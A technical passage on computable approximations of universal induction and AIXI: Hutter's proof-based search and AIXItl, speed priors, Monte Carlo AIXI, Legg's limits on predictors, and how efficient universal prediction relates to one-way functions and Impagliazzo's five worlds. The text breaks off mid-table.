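When the bound is easy to calculate, Hutter's algorithm is eventually at most about five times slower than the best program with a proof. The comparison excludes programs without a proof, which avoids a conflict with Manuel Blum's theorem that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster ones. The algorithm replaces the huge factor in Levin search with a huge constant $c_p$, roughly the time needed to go through every possible proof up to the length of the right one. Hutter calls the bounds on the constants "tremendous". For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, $c_p$ exceeds $10^{300}$ steps.

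### AIXItl

An agent has similar difficulty checking its choices, since the reward for one action doesn't show whether another would have led to more reward later. AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, also uses proofs.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter first considers limiting AIXI's environment programs to $l$ bits and $t$ steps each, which leaves the exhaustive search through actions and responses in place. He remarks that in chess this guarantees only that the agent plays at least as well as a brute-force search that takes time $t$, and such a search plays badly.

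AIXItl instead puts the limits on programs that choose actions, so it can also use programs with clever shortcuts. In each cycle, a candidate program outputs an action together with an estimate of the total reward it will earn from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. To keep out programs that output absurdly high numbers, it accepts only those for which a formal proof shows that the estimate never exceeds the program's true expected reward under AIXI's universal prior. The whole procedure is:

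1. Before the first cycle, generate every string of $l_P$ bits, check which of them are valid proofs of this kind, and keep the programs they are about.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run all remaining programs for up to $t$ steps each, and set the estimate to 0 for any that haven't finished.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate, observe the response, and return to step 3.

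Each cycle takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. With $l = 100$, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ programs. If each may run for a million steps, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40 billion years per action, roughly three times the age of the universe. Step 1 takes even longer, on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, because a proof about a program must contain the program and is usually much longer.

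Hutter proved that AIXItl's reward estimate is at least as high as that of any program within the limits on length, time and proof. The theorem compares proven estimates, which can differ greatly from actual rewards. Suppose a superb chess program comes with a proof only that its expected reward is at least 0.1, while a mediocre one comes with a proof that its expected reward is at least 0.3. AIXItl will follow the mediocre program. Hutter doubts that good decisions can be wholly separate from some kind of justification, but he concedes that it may not be possible to turn that justification into a reward estimate in a reasonable time.

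AIXItl may also switch programs in every cycle, so a program may have to continue a strategy that another one began. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through. The estimates refer to AIXI's universal prior, so a universal machine that makes this prior dogmatic would mislead AIXItl just as it misleads AIXI.

Encryption shows what the time limit changes. In RSA, the public key includes the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can decrypt the messages. AIXI needs hardly any data to read an encrypted message, because the key determines the primes and a short program can find them by trying every possibility. AIXItl has the same information, but if factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, none of its programs will find the primes within $t$ steps. According to Hutter, one of the theory's main insights is to separate how much data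 an agent needs from how much computation it needs. He admits that AIXItl leaves the computational part unsolved: "We seem to have transferred the AI problem just to a different level."

### Speed priors

AIXItl cuts every program off at the same limit. A speed prior instead gives a program less weight the longer it runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the first one, $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$, in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, added a variant called $S_{Kt}$ and worked out how well both predict and how long they take to compute. The definitions are

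$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}, \qquad S_{\mathrm{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where the sums run over programs that output $x$, $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to do so, and $\approx$ means equal up to a constant factor. In $S_{Kt}$, doubling a program's running time reduces its weight by as much as adding one bit to its length. All strings that no program can produce within $t$ steps have a combined weight of at most $1/t$. $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ penalises length more heavily, with two halvings per extra bit.

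Suppose a program $p$ generates a sequence without randomness, and $S_{Kt}$ always predicts the bit with more weight. Each error at least halves the weight of the sequence so far, because the bit that occurred had at most half of the available weight. This weight can't fall below $p$'s own contribution, $2^{-\ell(p)}/t(p,x)$, so the number of errors is at most $\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p,x)$. If $p$ has 100 bits and takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits, that is at most 140 errors in the first million bits. The same calculation for $M$ gives at most 100 errors over the whole infinite sequence, because its weights don't depend on running time.

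Filan and colleagues prove a similar bound for every random source whose probabilities a program can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time. The proof again uses dominance, but in a weaker form, in which $S_{Kt}$ gives each string at least its true probability divided by a polynomial. For $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ they prove only a bound involving the square of the true probability. With $n$ fair coin flips, each string has probability $2^{-n}$ but might get a weight of only about $2^{-2n}$, and the resulting limit on errors grows in proportion to $n$, which is no better than guessing.

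| | $S_{Kt}$ | $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in $n$ bits of a non-random sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | $O(\log n)$ | $O(\log n)$ |
| Extra loss over $n$ bits from a random source that a program can estimate in polynomial time | $O(\sqrt{n \log n})$ | no useful bound known |
| Time that suffices to approximate the prior on any string of $n$ bits | doubly exponential, $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ | exponential, $2^{O(n)}$ |
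| The same, along a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | exponential | polynomial |

$S_{Kt}$ takes longer to compute because it still gives a lot of weight to long programs that run quickly. Filan and colleagues' method runs in phases, and phase $k$ gives each program $p$ of up to $k$ bits $2^{k-\ell(p)}$ steps. After $k$ phases, the weight still missing from $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ is at most $2^{-k}$, but for $S_{Kt}$ their bound is only $2/(k+1)$. By these bounds, bringing the missing weight below a millionth takes 20 phases for $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$, or about 40 million steps. For $S_{Kt}$ it takes about two million phases, each at least twice as long as the last.

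The one polynomial entry in the table for computing time also omits a large constant factor in the number of steps, $2^{2\ell(p)}$, where $p$ is the program that prints the sequence. $O$ notation leaves this factor out because it doesn't grow with $n$. For a 100-bit program, it is about $10^{60}$.

Filan and colleagues also prove that no program can closely approximate either prior on all strings in polynomial time. As with $M$, the proof builds a sequence by choosing the less likely bit at each step. If the approximation ran in polynomial time, so would the program that prints this sequence. The error bound would then allow only about $\log n$ errors, but the predictor makes one at every step. This proof needs no unproved assumption. A predictor that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989 runs in polynomial time, but its user must choose in advance one polynomial limit on the running time of the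 sources, and it gives no guarantee for slower ones.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

The programs above keep a very general set of hypotheses but require an impossible amount of computation. In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Joel Veness and colleagues instead restricted the hypotheses to a set an ordinary computer could handle. Their agent has the same outline as AIXI, including a prior that favours simple models, but both of its main parts need much less computation.

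For prediction, the agent uses prediction suffix trees. Such a tree looks back through the most recent bits of the history until it reaches a leaf, and each leaf estimates the probability of the next bit from how often 0 and 1 have followed that context before. One tree might look at a single bit if it was a 0, and at three bits otherwise. An algorithm called context-tree weighting averages over all trees up to a chosen depth $D$. At every node it combines the two possibilities of stopping there and of looking one bit further back:

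$$P_{\text{node}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{\text{stop}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{\text{branch }0} \times P_{\text{branch }1}$$

At the root, this gives the exact weighted average over the trees, with larger trees weighted less. There are 677 trees of depth at most 4 and about 210 billion of depth at most 6, but each new bit changes only the nodes on a single path, which has seven nodes at depth 6. The computation needed to learn from a new observation doesn't increase with the agent's age, so the agent can run for millions of cycles.

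The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search instead of AIXI's exhaustive sums and maxima. The search samples possible futures at random and concentrates on the actions that have looked best so far. Veness and colleagues trained the agent on small problems such as tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a partially observable version of Pac-Man.

The guarantees apply to environments that follow unchanging rules and whose responses depend only on a fixed number of recent cycles. If the trees are deep enough to represent such an environment, the total squared prediction error after $n$ cycles is at most of order $\log n$, so the average error per cycle shrinks to zero. If the environment also never allows an irreversible mistake, the agent's average reward should approach the best possible over a long enough lifetime. The paper describes its argument for this as not completely rigorous,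 because the theorem it relies on covers a countable set of models and the agent's set is uncountable.

This set of trees leaves out most of what a program can do. Suppose an environment gives a reward on every thousandth cycle and otherwise looks the same. A very short program can count to a thousand, so AIXI would soon predict every reward. A tree that uses only the last 100 bits will learn only that rewards are rare. More computing time wouldn't change this, because averaging over all the trees perfectly would give the same result. Deeper trees do help, but they need far more data, since each new context starts with no observations.

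Later work has kept this general design while varying its parts. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes practical approximations of AIXI that combine various Bayesian mixtures with tree search or another learning algorithm. It also describes an alternative, Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions with a mixture of policies and then picks the best immediate action given those predictions. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Self-AIXI removes the exhaustive search but keeps the universal Bayesian foundation, so the uncomputable mixture remains. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) considers a model-free agent, which estimates the value of actions without first learning to predict the environment.

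### Legg's theorem

Each of these substitutes gives up either feasibility or generality. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a better design could avoid this trade-off, at least for prediction. The predictor may use unlimited time, memory and data. It only has to be a program that takes any finite string of bits, halts, and outputs a guess for the next bit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making errors, however late. The complexity of an infinite sequence $\omega$, written $K(\omega)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

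Legg first shows that every predictor $p$ fails on some sequence. Let the first bit be the opposite of what $p$ guesses when it has seen nothing, let the second be the opposite of what it guesses after seeing the first, and so on. If $p$ always guesses 0, for example, the sequence is all 1s. The predictor is wrong at every step. To print this sequence, a program needs only a copy of $p$ and a few fixed instructions for running it and flipping the result, so

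$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$$

where the constant $c$ is the same for every predictor.

Now suppose that $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. It doesn't learn $\omega$, so $K(\omega)$ must be greater than $n$. Combining this with the inequality above gives

$$K(p) > n - c.$$

So a predictor that learns all sequences up to complexity $n$ must itself have a complexity of nearly $n$ or more. Guessing at random doesn't help, because a program can calculate the predictor's probabilities and print whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess. The same limit applies to people if their guesses are computable, so the theorem doesn't support the Penrose–Lucas argument that human mathematicians can do something no machine can.

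A simple predictor cannot learn *all* sequences up to a high complexity, but it can learn some very complex ones. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that consists of a million random bits followed by endless 0s.

The bound is nearly exact, since Legg also constructs a predictor with a complexity of about $n + 2\log_2 n$ that learns them all. It runs every program of up to $n$ bits, waits until $h$ of them have printed more bits than it has received so far, and guesses the next bit from one that agrees with the data. Here $h$ is the number of these programs that print forever, and it is built into the predictor. Writing down $h$ takes about $n$ bits, which accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity. These bits describe which programs print forever, which no general method can determine, and contain nothing about the particular sequence.

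How much this matters depends on how long the sequences take to compute. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence that some program can print, taking fewer than $2^n$ steps for the first $n$ bits, however complex the sequence is. After seeing $n$ bits, this predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and follows the first that matches the data. Any faster-growing computable function could replace $2^n$. A sequence that only complex predictors can learn must therefore take longer than that to compute, and Legg calls such sequences "practically impossible to compute".

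The short predictor is very slow, needing about $10^{60}$ steps after only 100 bits. Legg notes that his argument also works when complexity includes running time, because flipping one bit adds almost nothing to a program's length or running time. A predictor that is both short and fast therefore fails on some sequence generated by a program that is nearly as short and fast.

AIXItl illustrates the same trade-off. Its program is short because the limits $l$, $t$ and $l_P$ enter it only as numbers. If AIXItl is rewarded for each correct prediction, Legg's construction gives a sequence that it never predicts correctly and that is hardly more complex than AIXItl itself. But computing each bit this way requires running the whole of AIXItl, which takes far longer than the $t$ steps that AIXItl allows its own programs.

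### What a formal system cannot prove about predictors

Sufficiently complex predictors exist, but Legg shows that beyond a certain complexity no predictor can be proved to work. The argument is similar to Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

For any number $n$, a program can search the proofs in a formal system that proves only true statements until it finds a proof that some particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity $n$, and then output that predictor. The program needs a description of the formal system, a proof checker, and the number $n$, which itself takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, or slightly more, to write down. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of the predictor. But any such predictor must have a complexity of nearly $n$, so for large $n$ the search never succeeds. Legg estimates that the threshold for $n$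 is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine.

Using Legg's construction with the number $h$, a mathematician can still list about $2^{2001}$ candidate programs for $n = 2{,}000$, one for each possible value of $h$, and prove that at least one of them learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. But if the threshold is near 1,000, the mathematician cannot prove which one does.

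Legg concludes that mathematics cannot be used to discover very powerful predictors and that their development must become mainly experimental. The theorem supports this only for predictors that must learn every sequence up to complexity $n$, including those that nobody could ever compute. Legg also proves a guarantee for a very broad class of sources, those whose sequences take fewer than $2^n$ steps, and the theorem doesn't rule out more such proofs.

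### Wyeth's two qualifications

Solomonoff's prior $M$ has a short definition, yet it learns every computable sequence. Wyeth observed in 2025 that this is consistent with Legg's theorem because $M$ isn't an algorithm. Its predictions are only limit computable, so the program that constructs the defeating sequence would never finish computing $M$'s first guess.

This is right, but it doesn't provide a simple predictor that always works. Any computable rule for when to stop refining the estimates turns $M$ into an ordinary program that halts, and Legg's construction gives a sequence that this program fails to predict. If the program stops later, that sequence just takes longer to compute. More computing time can therefore make a short program a better predictor, but only in the way Legg had already demonstrated with his short, slow predictor.

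Wyeth's other qualification concerns large language models. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, a 2025 post, he notes that the algorithm for training a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, is fairly simple. But by the time people use the model, it has absorbed a massive amount of text and become highly complicated, and this complicated model is what learns from the text of a prompt. A short program can thus acquire the complexity that Legg's theorem requires by taking in data never seen by the adversary who constructs the defeating sequence. In the extreme case, a few lines of code could read the first part of their input as another program and then run it.

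The theorem still applies to the trained model. Anyone with its parameters can produce a sequence it never learns by running it and choosing the least likely symbol at every step. But the shortest description of this sequence may be nearly as long as the model's, perhaps billions of bits, so the theorem no longer rules out the model learning every simpler sequence.

It may not learn them, however, because complexity alone isn't enough. A network with random parameters is also very complex but predicts nothing. Legg's construction needed the particular number $h$, and training data may not contain anything equivalent. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) tests a promising source of data by training neural networks on the output of programs for universal machines. Its results suggest that networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*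 (2026) examines how robust these learned predictors are.

However, data that a short program generates from coin flips cannot reliably provide what the theorem requires. If a training run uses a short program and a finite number of flips, another short program could in principle repeat the run for every possible result of the flips and print, at each step, the bit that fewer of the resulting networks predict. At each step, at least half of the networks would be wrong, so the chance of training one that learns this simple sequence is at most one half.

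This argument doesn't cover human text, because nobody knows a short program that generates it, so Wyeth's qualification holds there. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter raises the related possibility that evolution has stored uncomputable information of this sort in human genes. If so, a simple formula would not lead to an efficient algorithm for intelligence. There is no direct evidence for either possibility. This may not matter for most practical purposes, because the sequences in question take far longer to compute than anything a language model is likely to process.

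Wyeth draws a practical lesson for alignment from this. He thinks a fairly short program for intelligence is possible, but that after enough learning it would look like noise to anyone who inspected it. Being able to read the initial code would then do little to help people understand or trust the system it becomes.

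## Can universal prediction under a time limit be done efficiently?

Filan and colleagues' proof that no program can closely approximate a speed prior in polynomial time depends on sequences that take slightly longer to generate than the predictor takes to run. A fairer test gives the predictor more time than the source of the sequence. The source is an unknown program that generates the sequence in at most $t$ steps, while the predictor knows $t$ and may take any amount of time polynomial in $t$, such as $t^{10}$. Flipping the predictor's guesses no longer gives a counterexample, because a source limited to $t$ steps can't simulate a predictor that uses more. Whether an efficient predictor can pass this test on typical sources is the same question as whether secure cryptography is possible.

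The obstacle is computing the predictions, not a lack of data. Let $Q^t(x)$ be the probability that the universal machine has printed exactly $x$ after $t$ steps when $t$ coin flips supply its program. If an $s$-bit program generates the data, about one in $2^s$ sequences of coin flips begins with that program, so $Q^t$ has a version of the dominance property that lets Solomonoff's prior predict well. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, use this property to show that over a sequence of $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ symbols, up to a constant factor, predictions from $Q^t$ are within $\varepsilon$ of the true probabilities at all but a fraction $\delta$ of positions. For a 1,000-bit source with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.1, that is on the order of a million symbols. Computing the predictions is difficult because there are $2^t$ sequences of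 coin flips to consider.

### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

A function is one-way if a program can compute it in polynomial time but every randomised polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of inverting it. Inverting a function means finding, given its output on a random input, some input that produces that output. A chance is negligible if, for every $k$, it eventually falls below $1/n^k$ as the input length $n$ grows. Multiplying two large primes, as RSA does, is a standard candidate for a one-way function, but nobody has proved that any function is one-way.

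A pseudorandom generator is a polynomial-time program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Theorists can build one from any one-way function, and every pseudorandom generator is itself one-way, so either both exist or neither does.

Suppose a generator stretches a 128-bit seed to 16,384 bits. A program that prints the output needs only the seed and the generator's code, so if the code takes 1,000 bits, the program takes 1,128. An ideal predictor that weights programs by length makes at most one error per bit of this program, so it guesses at least 93% of the output correctly. A predictor that already knows the code makes at most 128 errors, because each error rules out at least half of the remaining seeds.

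An efficient predictor can do no better than chance if the generator is secure. Suppose one regularly guessed 52% of the bits correctly, or about 8,520 of them. With real coin flips the expected number is 8,192, and a score of 8,520 would come up less than once in a million trials. Counting the predictor's correct guesses would therefore distinguish the generator's output from coin flips. The ideal predictor gets around this by considering all $2^{128}$ seeds, which at $10^{18}$ seeds per second would take about ten trillion years. (Strictly, security is defined for seeds of growing length, since for a single length a search through all the seeds takes a fixed amount of time, however long.)

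### Universal extrapolation

Universal extrapolation means continuing a string as an unknown efficient program might have continued it. Given $x$, the algorithm must produce the next bits with approximately the probabilities that $Q^t$ gives them after $x$. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues, 2026) describes this as sampling in reverse, which means taking the output of an efficient random process and choosing uniformly at random among all the sequences of coin flips that would have produced it.

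Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin stated in 1990 that universal extrapolation is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist. The argument uses a function that takes a sequence of coin flips, runs the universal machine on it for $t$ steps, and returns the first part of what the machine prints. If no function is one-way, an efficient algorithm can invert this one on nearly all of its outputs, and a known refinement makes it choose almost evenly among the possible inputs. The predictor gives this algorithm the data so far, gets back a sequence of coin flips that would have produced that data, runs the machine on those flips, and outputs what the machine prints next. If 80% of the sequences that fit the data go on to print a 1, the predictor outputs a 1 about 80% of the time. Conversely, if one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, and no efficient algorithm can extrapolate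 their output.

Impagliazzo and Levin did not publish a formal definition of universal extrapolation or a proof, but Hirahara and Nanashima later supplied both. They assume that no one-way functions exist, even under a weak definition that requires a function to be hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths. Under this assumption, one randomised polynomial-time algorithm extrapolates accurately on all but a small share of the outputs of every efficient random process, at every large enough size. The usual definition requires a one-way function to be hard to invert at all large lengths. If we assume only that no functions of this kind exist, the algorithm is guaranteed to work at infinitely many sizes, but perhaps not at all of them.

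### The hardness of time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity

We can restate the same question in terms of $K^t(x)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ within $t$ steps. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist exactly when $K^t$ is mildly hard on average. "Mildly hard on average" means that for some polynomial $p$, every randomised polynomial-time algorithm gets $K^t$ wrong on at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of $n$-bit strings, for all sufficiently large $n$. The equivalence holds for every polynomial time limit $t(n) \geq (1+\varepsilon)n$, where $\varepsilon$ is any positive constant.

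The hardness is called mild because the length of the shortest program is easy to estimate roughly for most strings. Fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself, so the string's own length is nearly always a close estimate. The theorem concerns the difficulty of computing the exact value.

To get a one-way function from the hardness of $K^t$, Liu and Pass define a function that takes a number $\ell$ and a string of bits. It runs the first $\ell$ bits as a program for $t$ steps and outputs $\ell$ together with whatever the program printed. An algorithm that inverts this function can be used to compute $K^t(z)$ by trying $\ell = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ until it finds a program that prints $z$. On random inputs, the function produces each $n$-bit string with at least roughly $1/n$ times the probability that coin flips would give it, so an inverter that fails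 rarely enough on the function's outputs also fails rarely on random strings.

The proof of the other direction uses the fact that a pseudorandom string has a low $K^t$, provided that $t$ is long enough to run the generator, while a random string almost always has a high one. An algorithm that computed $K^t$ correctly on every string would therefore break the generator. But an algorithm that is right on *most* strings might be wrong on all the generator's outputs, because in the example above they make up only $2^{128}$ of the $2^{16384}$ possible strings. Liu and Pass solve this with a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and loses almost none of the seed's randomness. If it stretches 1,000 bits to 1,020, its outputs can make up about a millionth of all strings of that length. An algorithm that errs on one string in a billion would then have to be right on at least 99.9% of the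 outputs.

### What a proof in either direction would imply

If P equals NP, an efficient algorithm can invert every efficiently computable function, since it is easy to check whether a proposed input gives the right output. There are then no one-way functions, and universal extrapolation is possible. So a proof that universal extrapolation is infeasible on average would also prove that P differs from NP, which nobody has managed in more than fifty years. As far as anyone knows, a proof that P differs from NP wouldn't be enough to show that universal extrapolation is infeasible on average, because it would only show that some instances of NP problems are hard.

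An efficient universal extrapolator, however, would break every digital signature scheme and every encryption scheme whose key is shorter than the message. The claim that Solomonoff induction has no efficient counterpart for typical efficient sources is therefore exactly as certain as the security of cryptography. Decades of failed attacks on cryptography support the claim, but no one has proved it.

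The conjecture also concerns a predictor that must handle all efficient sources. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey of this field by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), points out that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms. For example, a predictor can do very well on weather or English text and still fail on encrypted files.

### Prediction if one-way functions do not exist

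Hirahara and Nanashima worked out how much an efficient predictor could learn if one-way functions do not exist. In their main example, an efficient process picks a secret starting state of $s$ bits. A second efficient process then produces outputs one at a time, updating the state each time. The predictor receives only the outputs, and at a random point it has to imitate the next one.

In 2006 Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum gave a learner for this task that needed the code of both processes and used about $s/(\varepsilon^4\delta^2)$ observations. Hirahara and Nanashima's learner applies universal extrapolation to its observations. It doesn't need the code, and $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ observations suffice. With the earlier values of 1,000 bits and 0.1, the number of observations falls from about a billion to about a million, ignoring constant factors.

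However, extrapolation alone isn't always the best way to make a decision. Suppose a label is 1 with probability 2/3, whatever else the learner observes. Always guessing 1 is right two thirds of the time, but an extrapolator that draws its guess from the correct probabilities is right only $(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 = 5/9$ of the time. Running the extrapolator many times and taking the majority guess fixes this. In general, Hirahara and Nanashima first design a "cheating" learner that is allowed to draw samples of the next observation, then replace those samples with extrapolations.

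They also prove that several learning tasks are equivalent on average, meaning that either all of them are feasible in polynomial time or none is. Besides the task above, these include learning an unknown distribution from independent samples and predicting labels nearly as well as the best possible function, even when no function fits the labels perfectly. All of these tasks are feasible exactly when infinitely-often one-way functions do not exist.

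These guarantees hold on average over sources as well as over data. They require that an efficient process choose the source, and the learner succeeds on most of its choices. They still don't match Solomonoff's guarantee, which covers every computable source.

### Computationally deep strings

The sources that an average can miss are computationally deep. The depth of a string at time $t$ is

$$\mathrm{cd}^t(x) = -\log_2 Q^t(x) - K(x),$$

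which is roughly the number of extra bits it takes to describe $x$ if the description has to work within $t$ steps. Among random programs that print $x$, approximately a fraction $2^{-\mathrm{cd}^t(x)}$ do so in time. A string of a million 1s is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A million coin flips are almost certainly shallow too, because even with unlimited time there is no short description to find.

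One example of a deep string is the alphabetically first $n$-bit string $x$ for which $Q^t(x)$ is at most $2^{-n}$. Such a string exists because the probabilities of all $2^n$ strings add up to at most 1. This definition is a short description of the string, but finding the string from it means calculating $Q^t$ by brute force. Within $t$ steps, the string looks as complex as $n$ coin flips, so its depth is nearly $n$.

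Efficient processes hardly ever produce deep strings. If $t$ is somewhat longer than the running time of the process, the probability that its output has depth above $k$ is at most about $t \cdot 2^{-k}$. For $t = 10^6$ and $k = 60$, that is about one in a trillion, up to a constant factor that depends on the process. The output of the pseudorandom generator is also shallow, because the seed and code that describe it also produce it quickly. It is unpredictable because the seed is hard to find.

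If one-way functions don't exist, Hirahara and Nanashima's learner works for every source, but its running time can grow exponentially with the depth of the source's description. A depth of 10 multiplies the running time by about a thousand, and a depth of 100 by about $10^{30}$. A program that contains a long table of results from an enormous calculation could be that deep, in which case the learner would do no better than a brute-force search.

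### Predicting every efficient source

Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, removed this dependence on depth, but only under a stronger assumption. Their predictor has to work for every randomised program of at most $s$ bits that prints at least $m$ symbols of $n$ bits each within $t$ steps. It is given $n$, $s$, $t$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ but no other information about the program. If $m is large enough, its prediction at a random position must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true distribution of the next symbol with probability at least $1-\delta$.

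The assumption is that some randomised polynomial-time algorithm can estimate time-bounded complexity on every input. Given any string $x$ and any $t$ that is not too small for printing $x$, the algorithm must with high probability output a number $\tilde K$ for which

$$K(x) \le \tilde K \le K^t(x) + c\log(t|x|),$$

where $|x|$ is the length of $x$ and $c$ is a constant. The estimate can be far from $K^t(x)$, because $K(x)$ may be much smaller. For the deep string above, almost any value from near 0 to slightly more than $n$ would do. What makes the assumption strong is that it allows no exceptional strings.

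| | Running time | Symbols needed | With $s=1{,}000$, $n=1$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor that knows $m$ in advance | $t^{O(1/\delta)}$ | $O(s/(\varepsilon^2\delta))$ | $10^6$ |
| Predictor that does not know $m$ | polynomial in $t$ | $s \cdot n^2/(\varepsilon^6\delta^5)$, up to logarithmic factors | $10^{14}$ |
| Lower bound for any predictor | unlimited | a constant times $s/\varepsilon^2 + s/\delta$ | $10^5$ |

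The lower bound needs no assumption. Part of it comes from the trick Legg used. The source's program contains about $s/2$ built-in bits, each chosen to be the value to which the predictor assigns lower probability. The resulting errors are unavoidable, so the sequence must be long enough that they make up only a fraction $\delta$ of it.

Hirahara and Nanashima show that an average-case form of the estimate exists exactly when an efficient algorithm can tell compressible strings from random ones without ever giving a wrong answer. The algorithm may output "don't know" on a small share of strings. If one-way functions don't exist, that gives only an algorithm that may make errors without flagging them, which is less useful. Liu and Pass illustrate the difference with random 3SAT problems that have 1,000 times as many conditions as variables. Nearly all of these have no solution, so an algorithm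 that always answers "no" is almost always right. But nobody knows an efficient algorithm that answers "no" for most of these problems and never does so for one that has a solution.

If an efficient algorithm can solve NP problems on average without undetected errors, then the estimate exists, and if the estimate exists, there are no one-way functions. Neither implication is known to hold in reverse. If the absence of one-way functions did imply that the estimate exists, the 2025 result would follow from that absence alone. The assumption may also be stronger than necessary, since Hirahara and Nanashima prove only that it suffices. However, a polynomial-time predictor that worked for every source would break auxiliary-input one-way functions, a weaker cryptographic tool than one-way functions. Each is a family of functions in which every efficient algorithm fails to invert some members, though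 which members may depend on the algorithm.

### Splitting the past into advice and context

The new idea in the proof is to use the data so far in two ways, as *context* and as *advice*. The predictor has to find programs whose output begins with the context, which is the hard inversion problem, whereas programs can simply read data used as advice. This distinction matters a great deal under a time limit but hardly matters with unlimited computation, because a program that can read the past can then also search for its causes.

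Hirahara and Nanashima cut the sequence into blocks and treat the completed blocks as advice, so only the unfinished block is context. When that context is short, the predictor can run random programs that can read the advice until one prints the context, and then let that program continue. This takes about a thousand attempts for a 10-bit context, up to a constant factor. If the whole past were the context, the same method would take $2^{1000}$ attempts after 1,000 bits.

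This shortcut doesn't work for every source. The 16,384 pseudorandom bits can be split into 128 blocks of 128 bits. The whole string has a description of 128 bits plus a constant. But if the generator is secure, an efficient program can't work out the seed from the earlier blocks, so it needs about 128 new bits for each block. The separate block descriptions add up to about 16,384 bits.

Hirahara and Nanashima's main lemma is that this can't happen if their assumption holds. Write $q^t(x \mid z)$ for minus the logarithm of the probability that a random program with access to $z$ prints $x$ within $t$ steps. For any string made up of blocks $x_1, \ldots, x_m$, where $x_{<i}$ stands for the blocks before $x_i$, they prove that

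$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} q^{\mathrm{poly}(t)}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;\le\; q^t(x_1,\ldots,x_m) + m\cdot O(\log t).$$

So describing the blocks one at a time takes at most about $\log t$ extra bits per block, up to a constant factor. The inequality alone would break every pseudorandom generator, because at least one block of the generator's output would appear unusually often among the outputs of random programs with access to the earlier blocks.

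Depth obeys a similar inequality. The output of an $s$-bit source almost always has a total depth of at most about $s$, and with enough blocks the average depth per block is only about $\log t$. On a block of that depth, the 2023 method of extrapolation takes polynomial time. The predictor can therefore fail on only a limited number of blocks from a deep source. Once the results of an enormous calculation have appeared in the data, the predictor can use them as advice instead of repeating the calculation.

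A few blocks may still be much deeper than average, and predicting all but a fraction $\delta$ of the blocks correctly takes time $t^{O(1/\delta)}$. For $\delta = 0.01$, the exponent is in the hundreds if the hidden constant is even a small whole number. The version that runs in time polynomial in $t$ regardless of $\delta$ works by repeatedly merging neighbouring blocks that are already predictable. Each round at least halves the number of blocks, so after about $\log_2(1/\delta)$ rounds only a fraction $\delta$ of the original number remain.

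In a theorem that needs no assumption, Hirahara and Nanashima prove that an efficient algorithm can predict the next bits of a source if and only if the source is compressible block by block in the way just described, with a total description length close to the source's entropy. The entropy is the shortest average description length that any code could achieve. The theorem covers prediction of single bits to a fixed accuracy, and extending it to long blocks is an open problem. It also provides an explicit family of predictors, one for each accuracy and polynomial time limit. If any efficient algorithm predicts a source well, some predictor in this family does too.

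So an optimal efficient predictor of this kind exists in theory, much as Levin search does for problems with checkable answers. A large hidden constant may make it too slow to use. Nobody knows how many sources it can predict. If the estimate of time-bounded complexity exists, it predicts every efficient source with a short enough program. If secure pseudorandom generators exist, it fails on some of these sources.

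### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in how hard NP problems are and what cryptography can do. Each is consistent with what has been proved so far. Goldberg and colleagues confirm that we still don't know which one we live in.

| World | What is true there | What an efficient predictor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP | Predict every efficient source, given enough data |
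| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | The same, if algorithms for NP problems make no undetected errors |
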